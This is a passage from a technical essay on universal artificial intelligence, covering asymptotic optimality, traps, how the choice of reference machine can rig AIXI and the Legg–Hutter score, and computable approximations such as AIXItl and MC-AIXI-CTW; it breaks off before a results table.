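*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. The argument uses two actions, up and down, with γ = 0.95.

1. In the first environment, up pays 0.5 and down pays nothing. Choosing down six times in a row leaves the agent at least 0.13 short of the best value, so a strongly optimal policy must stop doing this after some cycle T.
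2. The second environment is the same except that, after cycle T, the sixth down in a row pays 1, and so does every later down.
3. The policy never chooses down six times in a row after T, so it sees exactly what it would see in the first environment and never gets more than 0.5.
4. Choosing down throughout has a value of 0.77. The shortfall is therefore at least 0.27 forever.

Leike and Hutter called the strong version impossible in their 2015 list of optimality criteria, citing this theorem. But the proof requires a cycle after which the policy is certain never to explore in that way again, and a partly random policy may not have one. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t in cycle t explores less and less often but never stops.

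Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to build an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard in every computable environment, provided it doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Inq usually acts like AIXI, but at random moments it follows "expeditions" of various lengths, chosen to learn as much as possible about its environment. It is more likely to start one when it expects to learn more. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the expeditions eventually become rare.

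Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, gets arbitrarily close to the strong standard without modelling its environment. It predicts its future reward after each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but occasionally acts at random. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true probabilities of those rewards, which depend on how AIQI acts.

Several agents meet the weak standard. One uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With the two levers and a 4% chance that the right one pays, it would try the right lever after about 25 draws on average. Another agent, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*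 (2016) starts from earlier negative results, including Orseau's, that cast doubt on the Bayesian approach to such problems. It then proves that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling, itself a Bayesian method, shrinks to zero.

Even the weak standard is too high for measuring real systems. Every deterministic program fails it, so it can't rank such programs. Lattimore and Hutter show this by constructing, for each program, an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the program would choose. This is Putnam's argument with rewards in place of predictions.

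### Traps

Asymptotic optimality also doesn't penalize an agent for getting into a bad situation, because it compares the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent could deliberately enter a "hell" with no exit and count as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there.

An agent that must be asymptotically optimal in every environment can't keep avoiding places that look bad, because it must keep testing whether they are. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that the agent can't get near-maximal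 reward forever, since an agent that had found a way to do so could safely stop exploring. But for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, the conclusion holds without that assumption.

Regret measured against the best policy from the start would include the reward lost by falling into a trap. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no agent can guarantee that its average regret per cycle will shrink to zero in general environments, because a single early mistake can be permanent. Thompson sampling can guarantee this if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Much of reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption, which is reasonable for a video game that restarts but much less so for a robot that could fall down a staircase.

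AIXI's failure to explore forever looks less like a defect when exploring can be dangerous. If a lever might be connected to a bomb, leaving it alone is a reasonable choice. AIXI is still optimal, but only in the sense that it does best on average under its prior, so the value of this optimality depends on whether the prior is a good one.

### The end point of a continuum

In Google DeepMind's June 2026 report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues use the score without calculating it for any system. They describe artificial general intelligence as roughly matching a median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts in virtually every field. They place both on a continuum of Legg–Hutter scores with AIXI at the end, so they can discuss progress from one to the other without setting an exact threshold for either. They say their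 use of the score is "not literal".

They concede that neither AIXI nor the score is computable. They write that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need resources that grow very rapidly for linear gains in intelligence. They also accept that this theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

Their most useful clarification is that AIXI should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, not with the finished model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without data. To compare it with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might outperform AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI is only certain to perform better as the range of tasks approaches the full set of environments in the score.

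That set is open to objection because performance across all computable worlds may be a poor measure of usefulness in ours. The set could be restricted to tasks of present or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. The choice of reference machine may also matter in practice, and AIXI can't represent itself as part of its environment.

They are more generous about exploration, which they say AIXI handles implicitly, exploring until it is certain enough about its environment. This is true if certainty is judged by AIXI's own prior. By that standard, the agent that gave the right lever a 4% chance was also certain enough, even though it had never pulled that lever.

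The scores also do not necessarily form a continuum. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action leads to permanent reward or permanent failure. On that machine, no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

Genewein and colleagues also give a more concrete standard for superintelligence, which is that a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. Fixing the date addresses Legg and Hutter's complaint that IQ-style scores depend on a changing population. One could also judge whether a system had met this standard without knowing anything about its Legg–Hutter score.

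## How the choice of universal machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on its language. Sorting a list takes one word in a language with a built-in sort command and a dozen lines in a language without one. Kolmogorov complexity therefore depends on the reference machine, and so do the weights in Solomonoff induction, AIXI's actions and the Legg–Hutter score. A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can affect prediction, but no such theorem holds for agents. A suitable machine can put AIXI near the bottom of the ranking or an agent that does nothing near the top.

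### What invariance secures for prediction

Suppose a 2,000-bit interpreter makes machine U behave like machine V. If V prints a string x from some program, U can print x from the interpreter followed by that program, which is 2,000 bits longer. In general,

K(x on U) ≤ K(x on V) + c

where c is the length of the shortest interpreter for V on U. An interpreter in the other direction gives a bound the other way, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter. This is the invariance theorem. What makes it useful is that c doesn't depend on x.

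The same bound applies to the universal prior, for the same reason that the prior dominates every hypothesis in its mixture. U's prior gives every sequence at least 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that V's prior gives it, so the total log loss of the ideal predictor on U never exceeds that of the one on V by more than 2,000 bits. Over a billion symbols, that is at most 0.000002 bits per symbol.

The weak point is the interpreter, which can be very long. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example, which starts with an ordinary machine and a string of a million coin tosses. A second machine prints this string when its program is the single bit 0. When its program starts with a 1, it runs the remaining bits on the ordinary machine. The second machine is universal because it can do whatever the ordinary one can, using programs one bit longer. The string's probability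 is almost certainly about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ on the ordinary machine, but it is more than a half on the second.

On that string, the ideal predictor for the ordinary machine loses about a million bits, while the ideal predictor for the second machine loses less than one. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter that makes the ordinary machine behave like the second one has to contain the million tosses.

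Sterkenburg points out that the difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed machines shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, the choice of machines can make the difference arbitrarily large. Even with two fixed machines, there are sequences on which the two ideal predictors never converge. When a computable process generates the data, they do converge with probability one, because both approach the true probabilities.

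The choice of universal machine hardly matters for a trillion words of text, provided neither machine has the text built in, but it can matter more than any other factor for a file of a few hundred symbols.

### Why agents get no such protection

A predictor observes the next symbol regardless of its forecast, so the data eventually correct a bad prior, but an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so its bad prior may never be corrected.

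In the two-lever example, the right lever is worth trying only if the probability that it pays is above 4.8%. Suppose that one reference machine gives this a prior of 10% and another gives it 4%. An agent using the first prior would try the lever, and an agent using the second would not. As predictors, however, the two are nearly equivalent. If the right lever does pay, the predictor that started at 4% loses log₂(0.10/0.04) = 1.32 bits more in total than the one that started at 10%.

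As agents, they act differently from the first cycle. The agent that starts at 10% tries the right lever and, if it yields a reward, earns 1 in every cycle from then on. The agent that starts at 4% never tries it and earns 0.5 per cycle. The same difference in starting probability would add only 1.32 bits to a predictor's total loss, but here it can halve an agent's reward in every cycle.

Even when the agents stay the same, changing the universal machine can change how the score ranks them. In the earlier example with three environments, agent A scored slightly higher than agent B because A did better in the first environment, which was the simplest. Suppose that on another machine the first environment takes 4 bits and the second takes 2, instead of the other way round.

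| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight on the original machine | Weight on the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/256 | 1/256 |
| **A's score** | | | 0.238 | 0.107 |
| **B's score** | | | 0.235 | 0.272 |

A's score falls to less than half its earlier value and B now scores much higher than A, although both agents act exactly as before and no environment's complexity has changed by more than two bits.

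The invariance theorem applies to these weights. If no complexity changes by more than c bits, no weight or score changes by more than a factor of 2ᶜ. This guarantee is weak for a score between 0 and 1, because a c of 2,000 allows the score to move almost anywhere in its range. A fixed 2,000 bits matters less for log loss, which can grow without limit and eventually make that difference negligible.

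Bill Hibbard drew attention to this soon after Legg and Hutter proposed the score. They had argued that one can simply pick a universal machine, since complexity depends on it only up to a constant, although they cautioned that the choice could affect how agents compare. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves that without some constraint on the machine, a single environment can decide the score. Pick any environment, say a game of tic-tac-toe, and build a machine with these rules:

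1. The one-bit program "1" runs tic-tac-toe.
2. A program that starts with between one and ten 0s, followed by a 1, never produces anything.
3. A program that starts with eleven 0s runs the rest of its bits on an ordinary machine.

The definition of the score permits a universal machine that gives tic-tac-toe a weight of 1/2 and all other environments together a weight of less than 0.001. An agent's score on this machine is half its reward at tic-tac-toe plus a negligible remainder.

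### Two rigged priors

Hibbard rigged the score. Leike and Hutter went further in 2015 and rigged the agent, by choosing machines on which AIXI itself behaves badly.

Their *indifference prior* makes every action look equally good. It works for an agent that cares about a fixed number of cycles and ignores everything afterwards. Say that there are 20 cycles and two possible actions. The rigged machine treats each program as follows:

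1. It reads the first 20 bits and keeps them as a key.
2. In each cycle, it looks at the next bit of the key. If the bit is a 1, it replaces the agent's action with the other action.
3. It runs the rest of the program as an environment on an ordinary machine, which receives the altered actions.

The key is a sequence of coin tosses, so the altered actions are random too, whatever the agent chooses. For every program that rewards the left lever, an equally long one rewards the right lever. Each cycle uses a new bit of the key, so the agent can't infer later bits from experience. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

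Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural. All its programs are longer than 20 bits, and the proof fails if the agent's lifetime is extended without changing the machine. Prediction isn't guaranteed to work over such a short period either, because the usual error bound allows the ideal predictor to get the first 20 symbols wrong if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than 20 bits.

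The *dogmatic prior* doesn't need a fixed lifetime. It is built around a computable policy, which can be any one, such as "always pull the left lever". It uses an environment that behaves like an ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.001. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the prior is universal.

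The proof that AIXI obeys the policy is short:

1. As long as the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to everything it sees. No evidence can shift weight from one to the other, and the punishing environment keeps 99.9% of the total.
2. If the agent disobeys, it expects nothing from the punishing environment. The ordinary mixture can promise at most the maximum reward of 1, and has less than 0.1% of the weight. Disobeying is therefore worth less than 0.001.
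3. The agent obeys whenever it expects more than 0.001 from the policy.

An agent with this prior leaves the policy only when it expects almost no further reward from following it. Yet it predicts its own observations very well. While it follows the policy, its prior assigns each history just over half the probability that the ordinary mixture does, so its total log loss is only about one bit higher.

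Leike and Hutter consider a task in which an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it guesses correctly. If the policy gets every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI would follow it and earn a third of the available reward, while tossing a coin would earn half. When choosing among several levers, as in a casino, AIXI can get stuck on any lever that gives some reward. The problem goes away if the agent cares only about the next reward, since it is then "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

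Any agent that averages over a broad class of environments, not just AIXI, can have the same problem if someone is free to set the weights it gives them. Leike and Hutter mention a notable exception, where the agent can always get back to where it was and looks further ahead as time goes on.

### AIXI at the bottom, doing nothing at the top

Because of discounting, only a limited number of early cycles contribute much to an agent's value. One can make ε so small that AIXI never has a reason to leave the chosen policy during those cycles. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy, some reference machine makes AIXI earn almost exactly as much as that policy in every environment.

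**AIXI can score near the minimum.** An agent that minimizes reward gets the lowest possible score, and a finite, computable table of its early actions comes close. AIXI built on a universal machine that is dogmatic about following this table will score almost as badly when measured on an ordinary machine.

Choosing the scoring machine to disadvantage AIXI has the same effect, even if AIXI itself is unchanged. On the machine described earlier, the first action determines almost the entire score. If AIXI's first action leads to permanent failure there, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Hibbard had sketched a similar construction, with a table of AIXI's first actions and a rival that earns full reward wherever AIXI earns none.

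**Any computable policy can score near the maximum with the right choice of machine.** For example, a policy of doing nothing can be scored on the machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing. AIXI built on that machine has the top score by definition, and it does nothing until the remaining rewards are too small to matter much. The do-nothing policy therefore scores almost as high. The top score may still be low, since a score near the maximum means only that no other agent does much better on that machine.

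Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence because Pareto optimality, the one form of optimality that didn't depend on the choice of universal machine, turned out to hold for every policy.

### Short interpreters in both directions

An obvious response is to ban such machines as unnatural, but that requires a test of naturalness. One candidate is that a natural machine should need only a short interpreter to imitate an ordinary machine, and the ordinary machine should need only a short interpreter to imitate it. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on both costs for their own constructions:

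| Rigged machine | Bits needed to run the ordinary machine on it | Bits needed to run it on the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for m cycles | m | Complexity of the ordinary machine + complexity of m + a constant |
| Dogmatic prior | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | Complexity of the ordinary machine + complexity of the policy + complexity of ε + a constant |

Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only 10 extra bits when ε = 0.001, and fewer when ε is larger. A limit on the number of extra bits would therefore have to be tiny to have any effect. With ε = 0.4, the dogmatic machine needs only two extra bits, and an agent that has come to expect 0.5 from the left lever will still stay with it.

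The length of the translation program in the other direction grows with the complexity of the policy. Limiting that length would exclude a machine that is dogmatic about playing chess like a grandmaster. It would do little to exclude one that is dogmatic about doing nothing, because a program for doing nothing is very short. The test therefore lets through some of the worst cases. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that any such test compares a machine with an ordinary one, which someone still has to choose.

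### Müller's search for a natural machine

Müller looked for a way to identify unnatural machines without relying on an ordinary machine as a reference. He noticed that his second machine, which has a million coin tosses wired in, can imitate the ordinary machine after a single bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. This suggested that unnatural machines might always be hard to imitate.

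To make this precise, he defined a random walk among universal machines. Each step gives the current machine one random bit and moves to the machine that has already read that bit, which may behave quite differently. The machine with the tosses wired in becomes the ordinary machine after reading a 1. After reading a 0 it can only print its string, so it is no longer universal, and the walk never takes that step. If each machine came up in a stable share of the steps, its share would measure how natural it is. Averaging the universal priors of all machines, weighted by their shares, would then remove the arbitrary choice of machine.

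Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an endless series of universal machines in which machine number i reads i bits. If all of them are 0s, it becomes an ordinary machine, and otherwise it becomes machine number i + 1. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. The chance of never leaving is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … = 0.289

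A walk that reaches the first machine therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning to it. As the walk continues, the probability that it is at any particular machine approaches zero.

Smaller collections of machines can have stable shares. In one of Müller's examples, every machine turns into the same chosen machine whenever a certain string of bits appears in its input. If the string is 10 bits long, the chosen machine gets at least 1/1,024 of the visits. But the shares depend on the string and the chosen machine, so this approach still requires an arbitrary choice.

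Müller suspects that every other attempt would fail for a similar reason. Given any collection of machines with stable shares, we can swap some of their outputs by a fixed rule so that, for example, a machine prints 1010 wherever it used to print 0011. The altered machines form an equally good collection with different probabilities. Swapping outputs amounts to renaming the objects that the strings describe, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one set of names.

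This is a strong argument that no universal machine is uniquely correct, but it gives no reason to reject the common-sense view that a machine with the results of a million coin tosses built into it is an odd choice.

### Symmetry and exploration

Another proposal is a symmetric prior, which balances every punishment with an equal reward by pairing each environment with a mirror image of equal weight that gives 1 − r wherever the original gives r. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) does this with a single bit at the front of each program that sets whether the machine reverses the rewards. Any agent that ignores its rewards then scores halfway between the extremes on average, since whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the mirror image. Doing nothing can therefore no longer score better than acting at random, because both ignore rewards.

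But agents can still get stuck with a suboptimal policy. Suppose that most of the weight goes to a mirrored pair of environments in which leaving the policy is equally likely to lead to a reward of 1 for ever or 0 for ever. The expected reward for leaving is then about 0.5. An agent that gets 0.6 by following the policy won't try the other action, even if that action always gives a reward of 1. Symmetry doesn't affect the indifference prior, because a machine can scramble the actions and reverse the rewards at the same time.

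Extra exploration addresses the cause more directly. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, which is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever reference machine it uses. But to achieve this, it must take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

A long-run guarantee also implies little about a discounted score, which depends almost entirely on the early cycles, when the reference machine still governs what an agent does. An agent could score badly even if it had completely overcome its bad prior by the thousandth cycle.

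### Will any simple machine do?

A useful score has to be biased towards environments in which learning works. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. He proved that every agent then scores the average of the possible rewards. If those are 0 and 1, the most careful planner and an agent that flips a coin to choose its actions both score 0.5, because under these weights the past gives no information about the future.

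Hibbard suggested writing environments as programs in an ordinary programming language, with numerical variables and upper and lower limits on program length. The lower limit is meant to stop a handful of very short programs from dominating, and the numerical variables make the environments a little more like the physical world.

Legg and Veness accept that Hibbard's bad machines exist but doubt that anyone would pick one by accident. They say that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, favours environments that are easy to describe with lists. A machine resembling Prolog, which is built around logic, favours environments with logical rules. A much more complex machine could contain three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which would make the test more relevant to the real world but far harder to build.

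They chose a very simple machine and tested several learning programs on it. The programs they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. They call this only one data point, but are somewhat encouraged because it was the first and only machine they tried.

That is reasonable evidence that a sensible machine isn't hard to find, but small changes to one simple language can't show that the ranking is independent of the machine. The check is also somewhat circular, because the machine passed by reproducing a ranking that Legg and Veness already believed. The check isn't available when two agents are close or when nobody has a firm opinion about which is better.

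Legg and Veness also expected AIXI to score highly on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments from the test. The dogmatic prior, published four years later, undermines this expectation. An AIXI with that prior would follow the prior's policy during practice too, and would learn nothing about the alternatives unless its rewards fell almost to zero.

### The information vantage point

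In September 2026, Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland proposed a different way to choose. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* begins with a problem much like Hibbard's. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. We have seen it leave 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and we have to predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit the data, divided equally among the 19 possible answers, but most people would still say 0. They can't defend that answer by saying that similar guesses have worked before, because going from past problems to a new one is a guess of the same kind.

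So a predictor needs some bias. The paper recommends a bias towards what is accessible, rather than a search for what is simple in some absolute sense. Information is accessible to someone if a short string is enough to retrieve it from what they already have. To specify the text of *Hamlet*, a person with no resources needs the whole play, a person with an internet connection needs a one-line command, and a person who knows the play by heart needs only the title. Everything a person can already draw on is their *information vantage point*.

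The reference machine gets a second tape, called q, that holds background information, which might include software, data sets and a snapshot of the web. The new universal prior gives each sequence the probability that the machine prints it when running random bits as a program with access to q. A short program can now retrieve a long one from q by including only its address.

The paper's tighter regret bound is a theorem about Solomonoff induction with access to q. To derive it, let p be the rival's complete code, including any stored numbers.

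1. Give Solomonoff induction the rival's code p in place of q. It can now imitate the rival, so its loss is higher than the rival's by at most a constant.
2. Add q, so that it has both. This saves b bits, which is the information about the data that q adds to p.
3. Take p away, leaving only q. This costs a bits, which is the information about the data that p adds to q.
4. With q alone, Solomonoff induction therefore loses at most a − b bits more than the rival, plus a constant that depends only on the machine.

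Suppose the rival's code contains 500 bits of information about the data that the background lacks, while the background contains 800 bits that the rival lacks. The ideal predictor then outperforms the rival by at least 300 bits, apart from the constant.

Another theorem in the paper shows that if a procedure produces a rival from r bits of new code, the contents of q and any number of random bits, the rival's expected advantage in information is at most r bits plus a constant. If physical processes are computable, this bound applies to evolution, automated search and teams of engineers. They can find what is already implicit in q, but they can't create information about data that nobody has seen.

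This explains well what is wrong with Müller's second machine. If somebody already has a record of the million tosses, that record is part of q, and the ideal predictor can retrieve it with a short program. If nobody has one, nobody can build the second machine except by luck, and the ideal predictor loses to it only because the machine contains the results in advance.

### Removing the choice or relocating it

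An appendix to the paper explains that one can build any finite q into the machine. The result is another universal machine, and prediction with access to q is the same as ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. In this sense, choosing a vantage point is choosing a reference machine.

The choice is now based on what a particular observer knows, which is a matter of fact, whereas a mathematician may pick any universal machine. The original machine, underneath q, is still a convention. The paper describes it as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. It matters much less than before because q can hold interpreters for every other machine in common use, so switching to one of them lengthens a program only by a pointer.

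Some freedom remains in how to order the information on q, and the order favours some hypotheses over others, just as the choice of machine did. The paper mentions Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible 410-page book. Owning it would be useless, because the directions to a given book would be as long as the book. If the librarians put *Hamlet* on an altar by the door, the directions to it would be short.

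One must also decide whether to put past experience on q or in the sequence the predictor learns from. After a long run of 0s, a predictor with the run in its sequence becomes almost certain of another 0, whereas one that starts afresh with the run on q always gives a 1 some minimum probability. Starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new task, but the bound on total loss then grows with the number of tasks.

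The more serious problem with using the ideal as a benchmark is that it differs from one observer to another. A company with private data has a different q from a university, and both will have a different one next year. To compare two systems fairly, an evaluator would have to fix q and state what it contains. A system trained on data outside q could then beat the ideal without being a better learner.

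### Prediction, but not action

The theorem covers only log loss. With log loss, an uncertain predictor can limit its loss by giving each symbol a probability of 50%. Many tasks don't allow that, because they require a definite choice.

Suppose the ideal predictor must name the next symbol and loses a point for each mistake. Its natural strategy is to name the symbol with the higher probability. A version of Putnam's recipe produces a sequence on which this strategy is wrong every time, while either "always say 0" or "always say 1" is right at least half the time. After 1,000 symbols, the ideal predictor is at least 500 points behind one of these one-line programs, which contain no information about the data. The sequence is uncomputable, so it may never arise in practice. The paper suggests that adding a term for such sequences might make the bound hold, but leaves the details to future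 work.

Predicting a symbol is much easier than acting, because a wrong guess doesn't change what the predictor sees next. The paper mentions AIXI only in its closing discussion, as a model that could help people anticipate what capable agents will do. It doesn't prove any bound on an agent's reward.

Background information could help an agent with the two levers. If anyone has recorded what happens when the right lever moves, the record may be on q. If nobody has, the agent may still start from 4% and never try the right lever, and no theorem in the paper establishes whether it should have started from 10%. The dogmatic prior also remains possible, because Leike and Hutter's construction works starting from any universal mixture, including one with access to a finite q.

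### Treating the machine as knowledge

Some defenders of AIXI accept all these results but deny that they reveal a flaw. They argue that a reference machine encodes knowledge rather than perfect ignorance, much as a language with a word for something makes that thing easier to talk about. In their view, an agent that has reason to fear disaster if it experiments is right not to experiment, and a general theory of intelligence shouldn't require it to try every action anyway.

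They add that AIXI can still correct its beliefs if somebody supplies the right data. Suppose a dogmatic agent is given a history in which the right lever moved and produced a reward of 1. The punishing environment assigned that history a probability of zero, so the agent rules it out at once and relies on the ordinary mixture instead. The agent makes full use of this evidence, though it would never have gathered it by itself.

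This is a persuasive defence of AIXI as a target for designers, who want to put knowledge into their agents and would rather supply a record of a dangerous experiment than have the agent repeat it. The defence is less persuasive if the dogma is arbitrary. For example, the universal machine whose prior is dogmatic about doing nothing doesn't encode any knowledge that people have.

The defence also does little to justify the score as a measure of intelligence. If a reference machine encodes knowledge, a Legg–Hutter score partly measures how well an agent's assumptions match those of the person who chose the machine. Two researchers who chose different machines could agree on every reward that A and B earned in the three environments and still disagree about which agent is more intelligent.

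## Computable approximations of the ideal agent

AIXI's formula requires every possible program, unlimited running time for each, and a search through every future up to the last cycle. An agent on a real computer has to limit all three, and each limit loses part of the formula's guarantee.

### What each cut costs

If an agent mixes a smaller set of programs, the regret bound still holds, but only relative to the programs in that set. An agent whose hypotheses depend only on the last 20 bits will probably treat the binary digits of π as coin tosses forever, even though a short program can generate them.

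Shortening the planning depth removes much of the agent's reason to explore, even though discounting makes the distant rewards it ignores almost worthless. In the earlier example with two levers, an agent with a 1/4 chance of finding a generous lever should try it if four pulls remain. An agent that looks only two pulls ahead expects 0.875 from trying it and 1 from the safe lever, so it never learns whether the untried lever is generous.

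Limiting the running time weakens the agent more. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose public key is the product of two large primes. A short program can decrypt the message by searching for the primes, so AIXI has very little to learn, but no real computer could finish the search in time.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. RSA relies on a function that appears to be one-way, and most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. *The program is still there* (2026) shows that, under this assumption, a string can have a short program that is infeasible to find. It describes strings of ℓ² bits that fast programs of little more than ℓ bits can print. For large enough ℓ, a search whose running time is limited to a fixed power of ℓ has at most a negligible chance of finding even a fast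 program half as long as the string. If 1,000 is large enough, such a search would almost certainly fail to find a fast 500,000-bit program for a million-bit string, even though the string has one of roughly 1,000 bits.

According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), computing a time-limited version of the universal prior efficiently is roughly equivalent to there being no one-way functions. Relatedly, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that sequences can be predicted efficiently if time-limited Kolmogorov complexity is feasible to estimate. A fast approximation of Solomonoff induction that worked on all data would therefore break cryptographic codes. *Learning with Simulators* avoids this obstacle by sampling from the time-limited prior instead of computing its probabilities, which only requires tossing coins to generate a program and running it until the time is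 up.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI isn't limit-computable, so even with unlimited time, no program can produce trial actions that eventually settle on AIXI's exact choices. Hutter had written in 2000 that a program could do this. One obstacle is that when two actions have exactly the same value, the order of their estimated values can keep changing forever. A program can settle if any action within a small margin ε of the best will do, and the paper constructs a limit-computable agent that chooses this way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

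### AIXItl: searching for proofs

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) also described a version of AIXI, later known as AIXItl, that is limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle.

AIXItl treats each such program as a candidate agent rather than a model of the environment. In every cycle, each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward its policy can expect, and AIXItl performs the action with the highest estimate. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains why it isn't worth mixing the programs as models of the environment and then planning by brute force. That agent would outperform any other brute-force planner with the same limits, but a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly.

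This would fail if a program could print any number it liked, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overstate their expected reward:

1. Generate every string of a fixed length, P bits, and check whether it is a proof that some program never prints a number above its policy's expected reward under the universal prior.
2. Keep the programs that have such a proof, apart from any longer than l bits.
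3. In each cycle, run all of them for t steps. A program that hasn't finished by then gets a zero.
4. Perform the action with the highest number, add the resulting percept to the history, and go back to step 3.

Such proofs are possible even though the expected reward is uncomputable. Like the universal prior, the expected reward can be approximated from below if the sum isn't rescaled, so a program can add up the contributions it has found so far and print the total. This total never exceeds the true value, and one can prove this from the program's code alone.

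AIXItl's provable reward is always at least as high as that of any program within its time and length limits that has a short enough proof. But provable reward may be far below actual reward. If one program would earn 0.9 but has a provable reward of only 0.2, and another would earn 0.4 and all of it is provable, AIXItl follows the second. A neural network that plays superb chess comes with no proof of its strength, so its provable reward would be close to zero.

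Another weakness, according to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is that AIXItl may switch programs between cycles. The new program then has to continue a strategy it didn't start, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game.

The algorithm needs about 2ˡ × t steps per cycle, after a set-up of about P² × 2ᴾ steps. Let l be 100 bits, roughly the length of a 12-letter word, and let t be a million steps per program. On a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, about as fast as today's largest supercomputers, a single action could take 40 billion years, almost three times the age of the universe.

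The set-up is worse, because a proof has to specify the program it is about and is normally much longer than that program. With proofs of only 200 bits, the set-up would take about 2 × 10³⁹ years. Without the set-up, a computer that had to act once a second could handle programs of up to about 40 bits, or five characters of text.

Hutter thought a direct implementation might still work in toy environments, but he expected that removing the factor 2ˡ without giving up universality would be very difficult. AIXItl's behaviour approaches AIXI's as the limits on length, time and proofs grow, unlike that of most agents people have run.

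### MC-AIXI-CTW: a small world and sampled futures

Veness, Ng and colleagues gave up universality to build an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that runs on a desktop computer (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2009; journal version 2011). It replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with context tree weighting, and its full search of the future with Monte Carlo tree search.

Each hypothesis in context tree weighting is a tree that determines how many recent bits matter for predicting the next one. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that bit was a 1, but the last two bits if it was a 0. The tree keeps a count of the 0s and 1s that have followed each context it distinguishes. If a context has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), a formula closely related to Laplace's rule.

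Simpler trees get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. If a tree can look back at most two bits, there are five trees. The one that ignores the past has a weight of 1/2, and the others have 1/8 each. The number of trees rises to 26 at a depth of three, 677 at four and 458,330 at five. Veness and colleagues used depths of 32 to 96. Their program avoids listing the trees by averaging, at each point where a tree could branch, the prediction from stopping there with the prediction from looking further back. The result is exactly the weighted mixture of all the trees. A new bit affects only one path through these averages, so the work per bit grows in proportion to the depth.

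The planner needs a shortcut as well. Their version of tic-tac-toe has nine actions and 19,683 possible observations, so looking nine cycles ahead gives more than 10⁴⁷ branches. The planner samples a few thousand of them:

1. Starting from the present, follow the branches already explored. Prefer actions with a high average reward so far, with a bonus for those tried less often, and draw each percept from the model.
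2. On reaching unexplored territory, add one new branch and continue with random actions until the planning depth.
3. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path, and start again.

With an accurate model and unlimited samples, the estimates converge to those of a full search. But the agent looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, which is often too short a span to show the benefits of exploration. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random 90% to 99.99% of the time at first, and gradually less often after that.

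They tested it on eight small games and a version of Pac-Man. These are the results for four games whose optimum is known or follows from the rules:

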